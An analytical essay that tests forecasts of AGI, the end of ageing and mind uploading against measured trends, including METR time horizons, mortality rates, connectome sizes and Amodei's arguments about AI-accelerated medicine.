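Sceptics often break a forecast into steps and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in 2023 for a contest about the chance of AGI by 2043. They defined it demandingly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that people have already deployed on a large scale. The contest's judges had put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

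| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% |
| Finding a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Getting the running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Building cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expanding production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
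| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The method is useful because readers can see exactly where they disagree. Someone who is certain that the first three steps will succeed can set them to 100%, but the other seven still multiply to only about 10%. With ten steps, however, small differences in judgement change the answer a lot. If every step has a 90% chance, the product is 35%. At 80% it is 11%, and at 60% it is 0.6%. Someone who is slightly pessimistic about every step will therefore end up extremely confident that the steps won't all succeed.

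Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that any method that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They warn of two mistakes and argue that they avoided both. One is overlooking other routes to the same goal. The other is using a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

The second mistake can be enormous. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.6%. But suppose they all depend mainly on whether AI becomes a really good engineer, which has a 60% chance. If it does, each step has a 97% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 4.5% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 44%.

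Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give an answer that is too high. A forecaster who thinks of three steps at 90% each gets 73%. If he has forgotten five more at 80% each, the correct figure is 24%. Success at one step can make a later one less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that inventing AGI would make war and strict regulation more likely, so using the ordinary chance of peace would make their estimate too high.

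Optimists can make a similar mistake by treating alternative routes to a technology as independent when they aren't. Bostrom argues that several independent paths lead to the most powerful technologies, so if one is blocked, people can try another. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one works. But suppose all five need the same discovery, which has a 25% chance of being made, and each route has an 80% chance of working once it is. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 25%.

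Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast won't be settled until 2043, and rapid progress in AI since 2023 mainly affects its first few steps. They expected "stunning advancements" within twenty years and thought AGI was likely eventually. Their 0.4% estimate isn't a reason to dismiss human-level AI in general, because it is for a much harder goal that includes cheap robots and factories at an enormous scale.

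### Whether facts can settle the dispute

Fisher and Severini doubt that any of this will end the argument. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI soon and expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They argue that the two sides disagree mainly because of their beliefs about history and technological change, not because of technical facts. In their view, everyone has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep up with them or fall behind.

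Fisher and Severini are right that a trend can't prove its own continuation. Kurzweil and Modis could fit different curves to the same points, and no measurement taken before the bend would force either of them to abandon his curve. Fisher and Severini also show that evidence that looks neutral can depend on the assumption that the trend will continue. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected arguments like Kurzweil's and relied on surveys of experts, but many of those experts may have formed their views by reading people like Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini's criticism is strongest against Kurzweil's claim that growing intelligence is the destiny of the universe, which no observation this century could test.

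But they underestimate how much the facts can help. The philosopher John Searle may be right that a computer could never truly understand anything, but a computer might still design a drug that slows ageing, so we can forecast the drug without settling whether he is right. How far ahead to predict is also partly an empirical question, since Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly cost forecasts go wrong. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis's curve by comparing his 72% with the later 92%, an ordinary fact that counted against a view of history.

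The question about innovation and obstacles looks unanswerable mainly because it is so broad. Nobody can count all the obstacles in the world and compare them with all the innovations. But people can measure how much research it takes to double a chip's performance, or how many months of life medicine adds each year, and watch whether those figures rise or fall. Two people with opposite views of history should then both revise their estimates of a forecast's probability, even if one starts at 5% and the other at 60%. They may never agree completely, especially about events a century away, but they can check a forecast for 2032 when that year comes.

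## What the trends show for ageing, brains and machine intelligence

Kurzweil's date of 2032 is a forecast about death rates, which governments publish every year. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If a 60-year-old has a 1% chance of dying within the year, a 68-year-old has about 2% and a 76-year-old about 4%. Medical progress works in the opposite direction, by lowering the risk at each age. For a person of age x in year t, the yearly risk is roughly:

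risk = A × exp(bx − rt)

A sets the general level of risk, b is the rate at which risk rises with age (about 0.087 if it doubles every eight years), and r is the rate at which medicine lowers risk. Each year, x and t both go up by one, so a person's risk grows at the rate b − r. At longevity escape velocity, r equals b and her risk stops growing, so her remaining life expectancy stops shrinking.

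Death rates at every later age would therefore have to fall by about 8.3% a year, or halve every eight years. If they did, the 60-year-old's yearly risk would stay at 1% and she would live another hundred years on average. A single halving of death rates at every adult age would add only about eight years of life, and risk would go on doubling as before. Eliminating a disease that causes 30% of deaths would add only about four years.

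Progress has been much slower than this. When Kurzweil was writing in 2001, American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year, which corresponds to death rates falling by 1.7% a year. Even the fall in heart disease deaths that he cited as a success was only about 3% a year.

More recent American figures are worse. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, reports that life expectancy was growing by about 0.3% a year fifty years ago but has recently grown by only about 0.05% a year. It estimates that Americans may need more than 200 years to reach a life expectancy of 100. At a steady 0.05% a year, it would take more than 500 years. But drug overdoses and the pandemic killed many Americans well before old age, so the slowdown is weak evidence that people are nearing a biological limit.

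Researchers disagree about whether there is such a limit. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (2021) summarises both sides. Some argue that cells inevitably deteriorate, so people would still have a maximum lifespan even if cancer, diabetes and Parkinson's disease were cured. Others reply that death rates among people in their 80s and 90s have dropped significantly in recent decades. Even if the second group is right, that gives Kurzweil's prediction little support, because it requires death rates to fall several times faster than they have been falling. If death rates among people over 60 are still falling by only 2% or 3% a year in 2029, the pace would have to triple or quadruple within three years to meet his date.

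### Treatments aimed at ageing itself

A treatment that slowed ageing could extend life more than curing a single disease would, because it would reduce b, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age. If the risk doubled every 16 years from age 30 instead of every eight, and the other figures stayed the same, the age that half of adults reach would rise from about 81 to about 116. This is why people who hope for escape velocity want to treat ageing and not only the diseases it brings.

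*Escape Velocity* (De Grey, 2004) describes a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair expected medicine to lengthen human life by only a modest amount, perhaps 30%. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who worried about much longer lives, replied that modest successes in science often spur people to advances far beyond what they expected. De Grey thought Kass was right. The disagreement between Sinclair and Kass matters because escape velocity requires a series of successes, each arriving before the benefit of the last runs out.

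Sinclair later co-founded Life Biosciences, which is now testing one such treatment. In January, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* that the company had received American regulatory approval for the first human trial of partial "de-aging". On 9 June, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the first patient had received the treatment, ER-100.

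ER-100 delivers three genes to nerve cells in the eye. The genes make proteins that are supposed to restore a more youthful pattern of epigenetic marks, which control which genes a cell uses. Biologists call this partial reprogramming, because full reprogramming would turn the cell back into a kind of stem cell that could no longer do its job. The patients in the trial have glaucoma or a condition in which poor blood flow suddenly damages the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, but the researchers will also measure vision.

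According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, about 18 participants will each receive a single injection of ER-100. The eye is fairly contained, so it is a safer place to start. But a trial this small can miss serious harm. If ER-100 caused a dangerous side effect in one patient in a hundred, there would be an 83% chance that none of the 18 had it.

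If the patients see better, that will support Sinclair's idea that ageing is largely a loss of epigenetic information rather than irreversible damage, at least in these cells. Treating a whole body would be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, argues that neither reprogramming nor any other prominent proposal is likely to let people live as long as they like, because the body's parts depend so closely on each other that holding back ageing without harmful side effects would be exceedingly hard. Good results in animals or later trials could change that judgement about the difficulty. For now, the only evidence on partial reprogramming in people is one trial that started this year, which is too little to project a trend to 2032.

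### How much of a brain people have mapped

A natural measure of progress towards mind uploading is the size of the largest complete connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The first, published in 1986, was of a roundworm. The FlyWire consortium produced another in 2024. In June 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, researchers led from Harvard and Princeton published the first map to join a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Three months later, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the current record, a map with 125 million connections, in *A connectomics milestone*.

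| Year | What researchers mapped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm | 302 |
| 2020 | Half of a female fruit fly's brain | 25,000 |
| 2024 | A female fruit fly's whole brain | 139,255 |
| 2026 | A male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,000 |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 520,000 times as many as the male fly, so the record for the most neurons in a complete brain map would have to double 19 more times. Since 1986 it has doubled about every 4.4 years, which would put a complete human map in about 2110. Since 2020 it has doubled about every 2.2 years, which would put it in about 2068. We shouldn't trust either date, because the record grows in jumps as researchers move from one species to a larger one, and starting the trend in 2020 instead of 1986 moves the date by about forty years.

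To map a human brain by 2045, researchers would have to double the record every year. At that rate, they would have a complete map of a mouse brain, with roughly 100 million neurons, by about 2036. If they haven't done so by then, a forecaster who expects uploading by 2045 will need to explain how anyone could copy a human brain without a complete map of it.

Mammalian brains are proving difficult to reconstruct. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest samples so far. Researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and are now aiming for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the human brain, and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

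Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original roundworm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost kept falling at the same average rate, the total would drop to $1 billion in about 70 years. This assumes that human neurons cost no more to reconstruct than those of a fish, although they are larger and more complicated. AI could shorten the wait a lot, since recent AI methods have cut some important reconstruction errors by a factor of ten or more.

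Storage looks more manageable. Images of a whole human brain at this resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods have reduced such data by a factor of up to 128, which would bring the total down to about 16 to 22 million terabytes.

### From a map to a working mind

A connectome is mapped from dead tissue, so it doesn't record the activity that a mind depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" to mean that a computer reproduces the processes inside a brain that cause its behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to produce similar behaviour.

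They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. Kurzweil's "You 2", built from a person's messages, photographs and videos, would be a simulation in this sense, so even a very convincing version would not be progress towards copying the brain.

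The best brain models are of small animals. Roundworm models with a simulated body reproduce some of the animal's basic behaviours. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Some groups have used large computer clusters to simulate nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but they used greatly simplified neurons and had no human wiring diagram to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features, such as the accuracy of the wiring and the ability to learn, and none scored highly on all of them.

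Computing speed, the trend at the centre of Kurzweil's case, is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 0.1 petaflops, or a hundred trillion calculations per second, which a single modern chip can reach. The simulation would also need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest such chip has 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold the model, although moving data between chips is another bottleneck. Researchers still lack the information to put into the model. They don't yet know which biological details matter, and they can't work out how a neuron behaves from its wiring alone.

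Researchers could learn more by recording neurons in living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a roundworm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult because of physical limits that don't apply to dead tissue. This is a particular problem for Kurzweil, whose tiny robots would scan the brains of living people.

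Brain implants are weak evidence that merging or uploading has begun, though they are sometimes cited as such. Some paralysed patients can now move a cursor or produce computerised speech because electrodes in their brains read the signals produced when they try to move or speak. Other implants send signals in, for instance to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. A device can recognise that someone is trying to move her hand without recording what she remembers or how she thinks. An implant that monitored 5,000 neurons would reach only about one in 17 million of the brain's neurons.

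An implant that lets a patient type by thought may help her use a search engine faster than she could before, but it hasn't enlarged her mind, because her memory and reasoning are no better. Progress towards merging minds with machines would require evidence that people with an implant could learn or solve problems in ways they couldn't with an ordinary screen and keyboard. Faster typing or more patients with implants would be welcome, but wouldn't show this.

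### How long a task AI can complete

The measured trend in machine intelligence is far steeper. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve like this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(k × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon.

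In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months. By May 2026 METR listed a later model at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

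In the title of METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

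The speed of the trend seems fairly secure, but the horizons are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who treats every doubling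 of task length as an equal step will misjudge how fast AI was improving in different years.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

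Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers. A specialist who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of about three or four times. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, even the whole 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Staff may have started giving the AI harder jobs as it improved, which would hide some progress, so a few months of data can't establish whether real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark. They are still a good reason not to read "16 hours" as what AI can do in an ordinary office.

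AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi also reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

Sources disagree about how much of this acceleration is due to AI. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR attributed around 80% of it to AI but stressed that the figure was uncertain. METR was convinced that a faster increase in computing power for training was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute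 very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

Forecasts of AGI depend on the assumption that success on software tasks, which a computer can check automatically, will carry over to most other mental work. Many experts doubt this will happen soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, expected it in 2050. Together, these medians suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. These experts have underestimated AI before, and the survey's definition is stricter than many others, so their date doesn't directly contradict Hassabis's 2028 or 2029.

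Someone who expects AGI by 2029 should expect AI to get much better at messy work before then. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI doubled every four months from 16 minutes, it would reach about 17 hours by October 2028. If it were still under an hour by then, or if METR's staff were still rejecting every test the models designed, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

### Whether capable AI would transform the body

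AI is improving rapidly, at least on the narrow range of work that has been measured, but no comparable trend supports the forecasts about ageing and uploading. Death rates have never fallen by close to 8% a year for long, and brain maps are growing far too slowly to make uploading possible by 2045. The New Republic reports that computing power grew 20-quadrillion-fold in 80 years, while the record for brain maps has grown about 550-fold in 40. Forecasters who expect uploading or the end of ageing within a couple of decades are mostly relying on AI to speed up those slower trends.

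Amodei argued in 2024 that AI could do this for medicine. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the critical account of Kurzweil, imagines AI systems amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or laboratory robots to carry them out. Amodei expects them to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this could mean preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

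He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or change living things. He thinks more talent would produce them at least ten times as fast, because the same researchers often make several of them and some could have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so large numbers of AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

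Amodei argues more carefully than those who expect a superintelligence to transform everything overnight. He says intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and doubts anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one, since experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them. He also admits his list of likely advances isn't based on a rigorous method.

The discoveries he describes depend on noticing what others have overlooked, which is close to the kind of work METR found AI worst at. Companies have improved AI quickly in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to train a model to choose promising research, because it may take years to find out whether it chose well. Ageing is an extreme case, since an experiment on a person's lifespan ends only when that person dies. This objection applies to today's models and would be much weaker if AI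 learned to judge research as well as leading scientists do.

Even if AI compresses a century of medical progress into a decade, how much longer people would live depends on what that century would have brought. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's argument that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". But much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, and that gain can't be repeated. If the risk of death kept doubling with every eight years of age, a life expectancy of 150 would require death rates at each adult age to fall to about 1/660 of their present level. Slowing ageing itself would be an easier way to reach 150, but a prediction that relies on this needs evidence that ageing will be slowed.

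The table shows how much people would gain if AI delivered a century's worth of progress in ten years.

| Yearly gain in life expectancy without AI | Gain over a century | Yearly gain if AI delivers it in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 years (recent American rate) | 4 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.2 years (American rate around 2001) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 0.75 years (needed to go from 75 to 150) | 75 years | 7.5 years |

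At the first rate, people would not reach escape velocity even if Amodei were right about AI. At the second rate they would, at least for those ten years, though only just if AI delivered his lower figure of 50 years of progress in ten. So even if AI becomes very capable, it still matters whether life expectancy is running into a biological limit.

### Waiting for results in people

The most common objection to Amodei is that experiments on people are slow. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are spent waiting for results in patients. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 years. Even an infinitely fast AI would still need six. Running a hundred such projects side by side would produce more treatments, but it wouldn't produce the first one any sooner.

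Amodei accepts that regulation adds needless delay, but he thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in two. He expects the process to take about a year for a drug that works very well.

The statistics partly support him. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug reduces deaths among 70-year-olds, whose yearly risk would be about 2.4% on the figures used earlier. They would have to follow about 5,000 people for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. If the drug halved the death rate, they would need fewer than 700 people over five years, or about 3,800 over one year.

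But that calculation assumes the drug starts working immediately. The vaccine trials were quick partly because volunteers were catching COVID within weeks during a pandemic. A drug that slowed ageing might make little difference to anyone's risk of death for years, since it would leave existing damage in place. Reprogramming might act faster if it restored old cells, but researchers would need to know whether it caused cancer several years later. Healthy people could reasonably demand stronger proof of safety than dying patients do.

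Amodei suggests that AI could develop better experiments on cells and animals, or simulations accurate enough to replace some human trials. He thinks this would be especially useful for ageing, where researchers most need faster results. Kurzweil is also counting on such simulations, which he calls "simulated humans". But someone has to check the simulations against real people. Scientists have records of people who aged without treatment, but none of people who took an effective anti-ageing drug for thirty years, because no such drug has existed. Even a good model that draws on related data, such as the effects of existing drugs, could be wrong about the effects of an anti-ageing drug.

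Existing data are also noisy and incomplete, as Amodei knows from his work as a biologist. He replies that AI would run experiments to produce new data, not just analyse old data. That is a strong answer for laboratory work, where thousands of experiments can run at once, but a weaker one for human ageing, where the missing data are about what happens to people over decades.

The dates are also tight. If AI as capable as Amodei describes arrived in 2028, his 5 to 10 year period would end between 2033 and 2038. Some benefits would come earlier, but to meet Kurzweil's date of 2032, death rates would have to be falling by 8% a year before even the shorter period had ended. If such AI arrived in 2050, the period would end between 2055 and 2060, when Kurzweil would be at least 106. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years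 even with powerful AI.

If Amodei is right that AI will speed up medicine as a whole, drug development should improve before death rates change. Within a few years of the arrival of the AI he predicts, the time from the first idea for a drug to clear results in patients should fall sharply, and more of the drugs that enter human trials should work. If AI became as good as the best biologists but drugs still took as long and failed as often, the forecast about AI would have come true, but the forecast about human bodies would have lost its main support.
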